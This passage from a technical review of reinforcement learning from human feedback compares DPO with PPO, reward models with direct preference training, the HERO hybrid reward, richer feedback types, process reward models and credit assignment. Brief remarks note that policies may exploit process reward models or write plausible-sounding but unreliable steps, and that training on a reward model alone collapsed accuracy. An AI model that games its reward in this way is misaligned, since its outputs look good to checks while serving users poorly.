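| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
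| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of changing the dataset. Replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback improved DPO by 3.2 points.

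The average also combines gains on some skills with losses on others. PPO did better than DPO on coding with every dataset, by an average of 2.9 points, and worse on truthfulness with four of the five, for an average loss of 2.5 points. Its average gain of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where training made the model much less safe but PPO reduced safety less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO and DPO were about equally safe.

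A reward model can also score answers to prompts for which nobody has collected comparisons. Ivison and colleagues used this to train a language model specifically for school mathematics problems. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training set, PPO raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. The benefit was limited to training prompts that closely matched the test problems. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to general training did not improve the average score, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model gave worse results on prompts unlike those in its training data.

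Neither study separates the reward model from the new answers. PPO used both, and DPO used neither.

### How can a reward model help if it adds no information?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from the puzzle of why training a policy with a reward model would work better than training it directly on people's comparisons. Processing data can lose information about its source but never add any, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. A reward model is a processed version of the comparisons, so the labels it gives a policy's new answers add no information about human preferences. A policy trained directly on the comparisons should therefore do at least as well as one trained with the reward model.

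They strengthen the puzzle by proving that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under ideal conditions, regardless of how much data there is or how well it covers the possible answers. The most important condition is that the reward models available to RLHF are exactly those implied by the available policies. This roughly holds in practice because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same starting model.

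Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two methods also perform equally well in practice. They trained Pythia language models on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. The policy and the reward model started from the same imitation-trained model and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model differed only in its added scoring layer.

The experiment used the DPO loss in both conditions to rule out differences between PPO and DPO. One policy learned directly from the human comparisons. The other generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy learned to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. Both policies trained for the same number of steps.

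With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the policy without it. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. After ordinary DPO had finished, training the policy for one more round on the reward model's labels improved it more than a second pass through the human comparisons.

The judge's preferences cannot fully explain this last result, since the extra round also improved the policy on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise. The result also does not seem due to a poor baseline, since Swamy and colleagues spent considerable time tuning DPO, and it scored well above the figures in earlier studies. But all these results come from one task, and no people judged the summaries.

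### New answers or a better judge

The policy with a reward model had two advantages. It learned from its own summaries, whereas the human comparisons covered summaries from many sources, and a separate model scored its summaries. Some of the other experiments by Swamy and colleagues help separate the effects of these advantages.

In one, they replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries written by the starting policy, and GPT-4o chose the winners. This meant that ordinary DPO also learned from the policy's own summaries. A first round of training with a reward model then did only about as well as DPO, which suggests that much of the original gap came from which summaries the methods trained on. A further round, in which the DPO policy wrote new summaries and the reward model labelled them, still improved the results.

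That further round needed labels for summaries nobody had compared. People could have supplied them, and their labels would have contained new information, but every round would have had a cost. The reward model needed only computation to produce its labels. These experiments did not compare the reward model with people labeling the same new answers.

The number of new answers seems to matter little. Swamy and colleagues had the policy summarize nearly three times as many posts, with the reward model labelling the summaries, and the win rate hardly changed.

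In another experiment, they kept the answers the same and changed only the judge. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for every answer, so it can also rank answers. They compared three judges that had learned from the same comparisons:

- a separate reward model, which gives one score to each whole summary
- a policy trained without reference to the starting model, which scores a summary by adding up the log-probabilities of its words
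- a DPO policy, which adds up the changes in those log-probabilities since the start of training

The separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons most accurately, and the DPO policy predicted them least accurately. Each of the three judges then chose the best of several summaries from the same source. As the number of summaries increased, the judges' win rates came to rank in the same order as their accuracy. New summaries cannot explain this result because all three judges chose from the same ones. This is the study's clearest evidence that a separate reward model learns something from comparisons that a policy learns less well.

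Using the DPO policy's implied reward to choose among its summaries raised its win rate, so some of the benefit of ranking new answers does not require a separate reward model.

### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn from a few examples that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to pick the right turn in every cell, and learning this from comparisons takes examples from all over the maze.

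The same applies to the rewards that policies imply. A separate reward model gives one score to a finished summary. A policy has to choose each word before the rest of the summary exists, so its preference for that word has to reflect all the ways the summary could continue. That preference resembles an action value, Q(s, a), more than a reward. DPO therefore has to learn something as complicated as the policy, even though its loss looks like that of a reward model.

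On this account, RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, then computes which policy does best on it. DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. The reward model narrows the search without adding information about people. Swamy and colleagues prove that, again under ideal conditions, DPO would find the same solution as RLHF if it could be limited to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

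They looked for evidence that judging a summary is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. They then made two predictions about tasks where judging should be no easier than writing.

The first task was to write two-word summaries, which require little planning ahead. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the example pairs because no human comparisons of such summaries existed. Adding a round of training with a reward model to ordinary DPO raised the win rate by at most about one point.

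The second task used a version of ROUGE to choose the better summary and to grade the results. To predict this score perfectly, a reward model would need enough information to reproduce the human reference summary for every post. The reward model did not improve results on this task. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

Both predictions were correct, but each result has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries vary less in quality, so any method might gain little. In the ROUGE task, a reward model that has not seen the reference summary can't score a new answer accurately, and training on inaccurate scores would help little under almost any theory. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against its rivals.

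Swamy and colleagues also tested the rival explanations, though less directly. For example, some researchers attribute DPO's weakness to its failure to keep the policy close to the starting model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but the gap remained when they used the same form of regularisation in both conditions. Their own explanation implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because a policy could then learn directly what to do in every situation. They saw no sign of this in their data, and they infer that summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had.

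### Adding a learned score to an automatic check

Many mathematics and programming tasks have a verifiable reward, so developers can train on it alone or add a reward model, much as Knox and Stone added one to a task reward. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested a combination of the two, called HERO, on mathematical problems. Its reward model had learned from answers that a program could check for correctness, not from human preferences, so the experiment tests whether a learned score can improve on a programmed reward, but not whether human judgement can.

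An automatic check can reject a correct answer because of its format. On 750 answers to problems that are awkward to check, one strict program accepted only 10% of the correct answers, and the best program accepted 68%. The reward model accepted 92% of them at its most lenient setting, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

The second weakness is that the training algorithm, GRPO, has no score differences to learn from when the check gives every answer to a problem a 0 or every answer a 1.

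HERO uses the check to sort the answers into correct and wrong, and the reward model to rank the answers within each group. If r is an answer's score, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores in its group, the combined reward is

- wrong answers: −w + 2w · (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)
- correct answers: 1 − w + 2w · (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

HERO set the width w to 0.05 for training on problems whose answers are easy to check and to 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the reward model scores two correct answers 6 and 2, and two wrong answers 5 and 1. With a width of 0.05, the correct answers receive rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, and the wrong ones receive 0.05 and −0.05. The wrong answer scored 5 therefore receives much less reward than the correct answer scored 2. If all four answers are wrong, with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, they receive 0.05, 0, −0.025 and −0.05, so the policy can still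 learn which wrong answer was the least bad. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

Even though the width is small, with GRPO's usual rescaling the reward model would determine the whole update for any problem where the check treats all the answers alike. If four answers are all wrong, for example, the rescaling would enlarge the small differences among their rewards to full size.

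Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems at a time. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four tests whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Check alone | HERO |
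|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. The reward model's scores on each of the four easy tests are identical for hard and mixed training, which may be a copying error. "Hard to check" is a loose description of the training problems, because Tao and colleagues selected problems on which generated answers had failed the check, and some may just have been difficult to solve.

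With a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, HERO again had the best averages, but it led the better baseline by 2 to 6 points. On one of the hard tests, after training on problems that were easy to check, HERO scored 28.4, lower than the 31.6 achieved using the check alone.

The benefit of adding a reward model depended on how its score was combined with the check. Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum of the two, with three different weights. On the easy tests, the 4-billion-parameter model scored between 55.9 and 58.7 with the weighted sums, about the same as with the check alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard tests, it scored between 60.2 and 61.4 with the weighted sums and 61.0 with the check alone. It scored 73.2 with HERO, which uses the check to prevent the reward model from ranking a wrong answer above a correct one.

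The learned ranking also contributes less than HERO's advantage over the simple check suggests, because a more tolerant check can provide much of the improvement on answers that are hard to check. Another baseline used a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each answer matched the reference, which made it less sensitive to format. With mixed training problems, this baseline scored 63.3 on the hard tests, just below HERO's 64.1. With easy training problems, the gap was larger, with the baseline at 62.5 and HERO at 66.3.

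Some of the remaining gain may come from having intermediate rewards of any kind. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) compared two programmed rewards, neither of which used a reward model, on a task where a language model restores the order of a document's parts. One reward gave credit for a partly correct order, and the other only for a perfect one. One of the two models tested did about equally well with either reward, and the other did much worse without partial credit. To measure what HERO's learned scores add, researchers would have to compare HERO with a programmed reward for partial progress, which is difficult to write for mathematical reasoning.

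### Where DeepSeek-R1 used a learned reward

HERO's results support using a check to constrain the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues also trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone. Its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Over the same period, accuracy on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%, and by step 150 it was close to zero. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. The reward model had learned from checkable answers, so the collapse fits the theory that errors do most harm on answers unlike those in the training data. The collapse also means that results for the reward model alone depend heavily on when training stops. The corresponding model's MATH500 score of 79.6% in the table presumably comes from before a collapse or from a different run.

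The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, used no learned rewards in the training stages devoted to reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). They first trained an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO, using only programmed rewards. These rewards checked whether the answer was correct, for instance by running code, and whether it had the required format.

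R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and it mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the full model, the developers therefore used four stages:

1. They collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and trained the model to imitate them.
2. They used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with programmed rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
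3. They had the model generate many answers, kept the best, added data from other kinds of tasks, and trained on about 800,000 examples in all.
4. They used reinforcement learning again on tasks of every kind, now with reward models trained on preferences as well.

According to the survey, the stages come in this order because reasoning skills are fragile at first, and learned rewards become feasible only once the second and third stages have made those skills secure. The collapse that Tao and colleagues observed makes this plausible, although their reward model and training problems were different. But a successful recipe is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because it doesn't show how the model would have turned out with a learned reward in the second stage, or with a combination like HERO.

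In the fourth stage, the developers aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful while continuing to improve its reasoning. A simple program cannot check whether a response is helpful or harmful.

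## Comparisons of richer feedback with plain preferences

A preference comparison provides at most one bit of information, no matter how long the annotator studies the two behaviours or how much they notice. Richer feedback, such as reasons, comments or marks on individual errors, provides more information but usually takes longer to give. It is worth collecting only if it produces better policies than the extra comparisons annotators could have made in the same time.

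### How the extra information reaches the model

Suppose a supervisor watches two of the warehouse robot's runs and prefers the one through the wide corridor because the robot stays clear of the shelves. A standard reward model is trained only on the supervisor's choice, without the reason for it. It can fit that choice by rewarding distance from the shelves, but also by rewarding smooth turns or a particular stretch of floor.

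Designers can train the model to predict the reason, as an auxiliary target, along with the preference. Both predictions use the same internal features, so training favours features that track the distance to the shelves, and the reward can then depend on those features. Designers can also train a separate model for each quality, such as safety or speed, and add up the scores with weights they choose. Or the supervisor can label parts of a run, such as the moment the robot scraped a shelf, and the model learns to score each part.

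Free-form comments need an extra conversion step because the usual losses work with numbers and choices. A language model can turn a comment such as "you were too close to the second shelf" into labels for particular positions.

### Reason tags for a driving robot

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, tests reasons as an auxiliary target. Annotators watched pairs of clips in which a simulated off-road robot drove to a goal around obstacles. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. For each of 350 pairs, the annotators picked the better clip and ticked their reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model minimises

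L = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each tick and each blank. If the model gave an 80% probability to a tick for "safe clearance" and 30% to a tick for "shorter path", and the annotator ticked only "safe clearance", this loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.7 = 0.58, which adds 0.12 to the total.

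The third term, regularisation, uses no feedback. It penalises large scores and sudden changes in score from one step to the next. The penalty is the average squared score plus the squared change. Step scores of 1 and 3 fit the comparisons about as well as scores of 2 and 2, but their penalty is 5 + 4 = 9 instead of 4 + 0 = 4, so training favours the equal scores.

The policy then learns from the task reward plus λ times the model's score, with both rescaled to a common range. This stage does not use the predicted reasons, so the tags can help only by improving the features from which the model computes its score.

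The robot reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of attempts with the task reward alone, and in 77.5% with the human reward model added at λ = 0.2. The task reward was a reasonable baseline because it already penalised driving close to obstacles and jerky control. But Nayak and colleagues report only 30 attempts per method across four scenes. The ten-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points if that means 30 attempts in each scene, or about 11 points if it means 30 in total. Neither figure accounts for variation between training runs, so the gain could be due to chance.

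They also trained policies on four versions of the reward model, all fitted to the same 350 pairs. Clearance is the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle.

| Terms in the loss | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Clearance, λ = 0.1 | Clearance, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 1.90 | 2.01 |
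| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 1.99 | 2.18 |

Much of the gain does not require richer feedback. Regularisation without reasons gave the highest success rate, and it requires no extra work from annotators. Adding reasons to a regularised model raised success by about 3 points at the lower weight but reduced it by about 8 at the higher one. The model fitted to preferences alone did no better than the task reward alone, which achieved 67.5%. This suggests that how designers turn comparisons into a reward for each step matters more here than the reasons do.

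That last comparison is weak, however, because its figures come from two experiments that may not be comparable. The second experiment has no policy trained on the task reward alone. Its full model reached 73.3% at λ = 0.2, whereas the combined policy in the first experiment reached 77.5% at the same weight.

The evidence that the reasons helped is stronger for clearance, which rose in all four cases where Nayak and colleagues added reasons. Clearance is also the measure most likely to show an effect, since "safe clearance" was one of the tags. But the differences at λ = 0.1 are no larger than the reported variation between runs.

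Three annotators also judged matched pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced each run. They chose the preferences-only policies in 33% of cases at the lower weight and 23% at the higher one. Adding reasons raised these figures to 65% and 67%, while regularisation alone raised them to 68% and 82%. Using both did slightly worse than regularisation alone, so the annotators saw no benefit from reasons once the model was regularised.

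The design favours the reasons because every model used the same pairs, without accounting for the time spent ticking reasons. If ticking them made each comparison take 50% longer, a fair baseline would have had 525 plain comparisons. The design also puts the reasons at a disadvantage, because the model predicts them from the preferred clip alone. A reason such as "shorter path" describes how two clips differ, so a model that saw both might have learned more from the same reasons.

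### Comments in place of comparisons

Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, replaced comparisons with written comments and tested this with 26 people. Their agent crosses a grid of 50 squares in ten steps, each up or to the right, and tries to follow a path that only the person can see. Household objects on the grid serve as landmarks. After each run, the person writes a comment, and GPT-4o uses the comment, the run and the landmarks' positions to label squares as on or off the path.

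The agent keeps a probability for each square, starting at 50%. One positive label raises it to 75% and a second to 83%. The agent takes the best route according to these probabilities, so any error in its route comes from the reward model rather than from poor optimisation. Each session had four rounds of feedback.

| Feedback | Source | Sessions that ended with a perfect path |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions on how to write them | People | 25.5% |
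| Comments, without these instructions | People | 0% |
| Preference comparisons | People | 0% |
| Overall verdicts, such as "amazing" | People | 0% |
| True score for each square visited | Program | 25.0% |
| True total for the whole run | Program | 0% |

When people were instructed to judge each run separately and to name steps or landmarks, comments reduced the number of wrong steps to about a third of its initial value, significantly lower than with comparisons (p = 0.002). Without these instructions, comments did no better than comparisons (p = 0.55). People had told the agent to "follow the gray path", which it could not detect, or to go back to an earlier attempt that the language model had no information about. The advantage therefore depends on people learning what the language model can interpret.

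A comment can also describe squares the agent has never visited, whereas a comparison covers only what the agent did. The error fell by 42% after a single comment from an instructed person, more than it did after one round of true scores for the visited squares.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues held the number of rounds equal, but not the time. The comments averaged about 17 words, which take around 26 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Contractors in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per comparison. If comparisons on the grid were as quick, people could have made at least five in the time it took to write one comment. The small number of rounds also made a perfect path almost impossible with preferences, because four binary answers can distinguish at most 16 possibilities and the grid has many more paths. The reduction in wrong steps is therefore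 more informative than the difference in perfect paths.

The significance tests treat sessions as independent, although most participants contributed several. If sessions by the same person resemble each other, the true p-values are higher.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested comments on a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, with one of the researchers giving all the feedback. Ten comments taught the cube agent to make an orange X on the front face, while ten comparisons taught it almost nothing. Nearly every comment described the finished pattern, which choosing between two videos can't do. Someone who can describe a goal that precisely can often program a reward for it. The researchers had done so, giving points for each correct orange square, but the agent trained on those points got stuck with three of the five squares correct. Comments could also point out the agent's current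 mistake, such as a red square in the top right corner.

### Marking the errors in an answer

Long answers are slower and harder to compare. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied answers to factual questions, based on supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information. They trained a separate reward model to detect each kind of problem. The policy received relevance and accuracy scores as it finished each part of the answer, and a completeness score at the end.

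The paper illustrates this with a question about whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The policy first writes that water takes longer to boil there, which is relevant but marked as false, and receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. It then writes that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is relevant and true, and receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus 0.3 for completeness. A reward model trained on preferences gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't indicate which sentence was wrong.

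This study comes closest to holding annotator time equal. Workers took about six minutes per question either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four answers in all six possible pairs. The comparisons took as long as marking errors because workers had to read four long answers and look for errors in each. Both sets of reward models used feedback on about 2,800 questions.

The same workers then judged the final policies on 200 questions. The policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of each kind, and its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, the workers rated its answer better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in 45%. That is 61 wins against 49 losses, and two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 30% of the time. The improvement is therefore clearer on the qualities the annotators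 had marked than on overall quality, which is what matters to a user.

The preference baseline may also have been unusually weak. Its reward model correctly predicted 57.2% of held-out choices, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to overall quality being ambiguous, and their annotators agreed more on specific errors than on preferences.

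With separate reward models, designers must also decide how much each quality matters. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became more factual, more complete and 46% longer, but less relevant. This change suits a product whose users want long answers. With comparisons, annotators make the trade-off, so designers don't have to guess the weights.

### Step labels and outcome labels

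Another experiment by Wu and colleagues separates the timing of a reward from the richness of the feedback. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity scorer as the reward model. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. If the scores after the first, second and third sentences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5.

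When the sentence-level rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so both policies had the same goal apart from any discounting. Yet the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs per prompt fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end, and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. The same scorer produced both the rewards and the final grades, and no people judged the texts. Feedback on parts of an answer can evidently help a good deal without requiring anything new from annotators.

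In mathematical reasoning, researchers use process reward models, which score each step of a solution, while an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the usual label is the position of the first wrong step, because it's often unclear what counts as correct after that. One common reward for a step is the logarithm of the probability that it is correct, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

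Since this logarithm is never positive, additional steps can only lower the score. Three steps that each have a 90% chance of being correct score −0.32 in total, while ten steps that each have a 95% chance score −0.51. The lower score is reasonable if a solution should be judged by its chance of containing no mistakes, but it also encourages a policy to leave steps out. The textbook also warns that a policy may learn to write steps that sound correct while becoming less reliable.

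Two programmed baselines from Martín-Urcelay and colleagues allow a recent, though artificial, comparison of step-level and outcome feedback. If the agent takes four correct steps out of ten, step-level feedback identifies those four, while outcome feedback gives all ten squares equal credit. After four rounds, the agent with step-level feedback made less than half as many errors as the agent with outcome feedback. But it had received ten labels per run, while the other had received only one number. A person would take longer to provide ten labels and might get some wrong.

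Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) considers human step labelling too laborious for the amounts of data developers now use, and instead derives a score for each word from outcome labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model to reason about a solution, label each step as valid or invalid, and predict whether the final result is correct. The model is rewarded only for its prediction of the final result. The paper argues that this favours careful checking when the model must check the steps to predict the outcome. If the model can recognise a wrong answer without following the reasoning, its step labels may be poor even though its predictions are accurate.

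Where a program can check the final answer, developers can keep that check and supplement it with step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) does this because an automatic check is reliable but gives no information about individual steps. A process reward model provides that information, though it can be biased or exploited. Tao and colleagues combined a check with a learned score for similar reasons.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

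Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more kinds of feedback than any of these studies, but without human annotators. Across ten simulated driving and robot tasks, a program produced 10,000 items of each type:

- ratings of clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by a well-trained agent
- corrections, in which that agent improves on a given clip
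- descriptions, which give the average task reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such descriptions

Metz and colleagues fitted a reward model to each type of feedback and trained policies on that model, repeating both steps with five datasets. Other types matched or beat plain comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. When they added errors to the feedback, descriptions also held up better than ratings or plain comparisons.

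Much of this ranking follows from how the program generated the feedback. A description gives the reward model the average task reward for something very close to a single step, so fitting descriptions is almost the same as copying the task reward, while a comparison shows only which of two 50-step clips had the higher total. Real people could hardly state a numerical reward for a set of joint angles and speeds, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect. Comparing equal numbers of items also ignores differences in effort, because controlling a robot for 50 steps takes much more work than choosing a clip.

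Combining all six types of feedback didn't reliably produce a better reward. An average of the six reward models matched the best single type on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the single types did on average.

### What simple feedback has in its favour

Even with unlimited time, more detailed labels can produce a less accurate reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for overall quality. One reward model predicted the overall rating directly. Others predicted up to 12 attributes, such as brightness, distortion or whether the image showed the requested objects, then combined them into an overall score. The direct model was more accurate with the same number of images. Its lead was larger on a fixed budget, because attribute labels took money that could have bought more overall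 ratings.

However, the attribute labels came from AI models and may not have matched what people saw. Despite the difference in accuracy, people preferred the images selected by the two models almost equally often. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the detailed model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest. Collins and colleagues used this selection as a substitute for training an image generator, so they did not compare trained policies.

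To find out when attributes help, they defined an artificial quality score based on three known attributes. A model trained on those three beat the direct model, but one trained on other attributes did much worse. Designers who collect detailed feedback have to know in advance which qualities matter, while an overall judgement can reflect qualities nobody thought to list.

A longer list of attributes takes more time to judge. Judging which of two images was better overall took 52.7 seconds on average, while judging all eight attributes of image quality took 186 seconds, about three and a half times as long. Judging distortion alone took 56.1 seconds, and judging funniness took 12.8.

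*When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically for a learner that has to predict K separate quantities. A coarse label combines them by an unknown rule, while a fine label gives each one. Coarse labels are worth buying only if they are cheap or precise enough, and even free ones can reduce the cost of reaching a given accuracy by at most a fraction 1/K. This result supports detailed feedback when designers need all the quantities, but a reward model usually needs only the overall score, which a coarse label measures directly.

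For language models, Wang and colleagues had people explain their preferences in writing, then compared training on the explanations with training on the plain choices, using the same prompts and answers. A model trained to write the explanation before naming the better answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model of the same type trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. Explanations raised the score on difficult chat questions from 80.0 to 82.2 but lowered the score on mathematics and programming from 90.9 to 84.9. A model trained on ratings of five attributes also did slightly worse than one trained on a single rating of helpfulness, at 92.4 against 93.0. All these scores measure reward models, so they don't show how policies trained with those models would have compared.

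Reasons may help more when training uses them differently. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds them to a direct preference method and reports significant improvements over preferences alone. A language model wrote the reasons because human-written ones would have been too expensive. One policy trained on flawed reasons won less than 1% of its comparisons with a policy trained on correct and relevant ones.

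Simple comparisons are easier to collect in large numbers. HH-RLHF contains roughly 60 comparisons for every question with marked errors in Wu and colleagues' dataset. Annotators don't need a list of error types, and developers don't need to set weights or have a language model translate the feedback.

Comparisons are not always more consistent, though. Wang and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for the raw preferences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.88 after they kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs on which people still disagreed or had no clear preference. Comments can vary far more. For example, when Martín-Urcelay and colleagues showed several people the same grids, the labels derived from two people's comments overlapped by only 10%, or 22% when people were given instructions.

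An easy way to enrich a comparison is to ask how much better the preferred behaviour is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that reward models learned better from five levels of preference than from two, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The result also depends on how the model uses the answer. Wang and colleagues improved on plain preferences by giving strong preferences more weight, but using the same labels to require a larger gap between the two scores gave no overall improvement.

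## Feedback given after the outcome is known

Feedback can come after an action in two senses. A supervisor may react a second or two late to something the warehouse robot has just done. This reaction contains the same information as a prompt one, provided the training program works out which action it refers to. Or the supervisor may wait to see how the whole trip turns out. They then know more, so their feedback contains different information, and they may judge the robot's choice at the junction differently than they would have at the time.

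### Matching a late signal to earlier actions

Researchers call the matching problem credit assignment. In the mountain-car experiments, TAMER dealt with it by spreading each key press over a window of recent steps. Suppose the robot moves once a second and scrapes a shelf at second 8, and the supervisor presses the disapproval key at second 10. If the window covers the three steps before the press, the steps at seconds 7, 8 and 9 each receive −1/3, although only the step at second 8 did damage. The error shrinks as feedback accumulates, because turning into a shelf receives −1/3 nearly every time, whereas an ordinary forward step that falls inside a window one time in 20 averages about −0.02.

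The window has to be long enough to cover slow reactions, but a longer window divides the blame among more actions. The window also misses causes that came before it. If the robot scraped the shelf because it had chosen the narrow gap a minute earlier, the choice of route gets no blame.

Annotators who work from recordings can go back to the exact moment when an agent made progress or went wrong. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) collected feedback this way for agents in a simulated house. In each five-minute episode, a person asked the agent questions or gave it instructions, such as to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. Annotators then watched the recording and marked moments of progress or regress. They made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

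The researchers treated each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. They did not ask for comparisons between episodes because two free-form interactions are usually too different to compare. Their reward model estimates a utility U for everything the agent has observed up to a given time. If a positive mark lay between two moments, they treated the later one as preferred and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two utilities.

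Suppose an annotator puts a positive mark at second 40, when the agent picks up the tissue roll. The moments at seconds 39 and 41 form one training pair, and those at seconds 30 and 50 can form another. The program skips any pair with both positive and negative marks between its two moments. No single pair shows what the annotator liked, but across many episodes the model can learn that utility rises when the agent picks up the right object.

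The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). If picking up the roll raises utility from 0.2 to 1.2, the reward is 1, and if dropping it lowers utility back to 0.2, the reward is −1. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. Here, though, the final utility remains in the total, and the agent's goal is to raise it.

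Abramson and colleagues trained an agent to imitate people, then trained it further with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. People judged 89% of its live interactions successful, which was about 93% of the rate for humans in the same role and significantly higher than the rate for imitation alone. It also beat an imitation agent more than twice its size. Other agents trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly when people made up their own instructions. The programmed rewards covered only a small part of what people asked for, so this comparison favours the human reward model.

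The researchers repeated the whole cycle for one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent and another 66,000 with the first agent trained on the reward model. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people did.

Although the annotators could see what happened next, they mostly judged one moment at a time. Abramson and colleagues worry that this could make agents short-sighted. For instance, if annotators usually mark putting down the requested object as regress, an agent may keep holding the object even when opening a door requires a free hand.

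A program can also use the final outcome to look for causes many steps earlier. After a language agent finishes a task, *RELACE* (2026) adds the final observation to the context of each earlier action and measures how much this changes the policy's probability of taking that action. If the probability of opening a particular file rises from 10% to 30% when the result is added, opening the file probably helped produce that result. The method needs no human marks, but it estimates only which actions led to an outcome, so a separate reward has to show whether the outcome was good.

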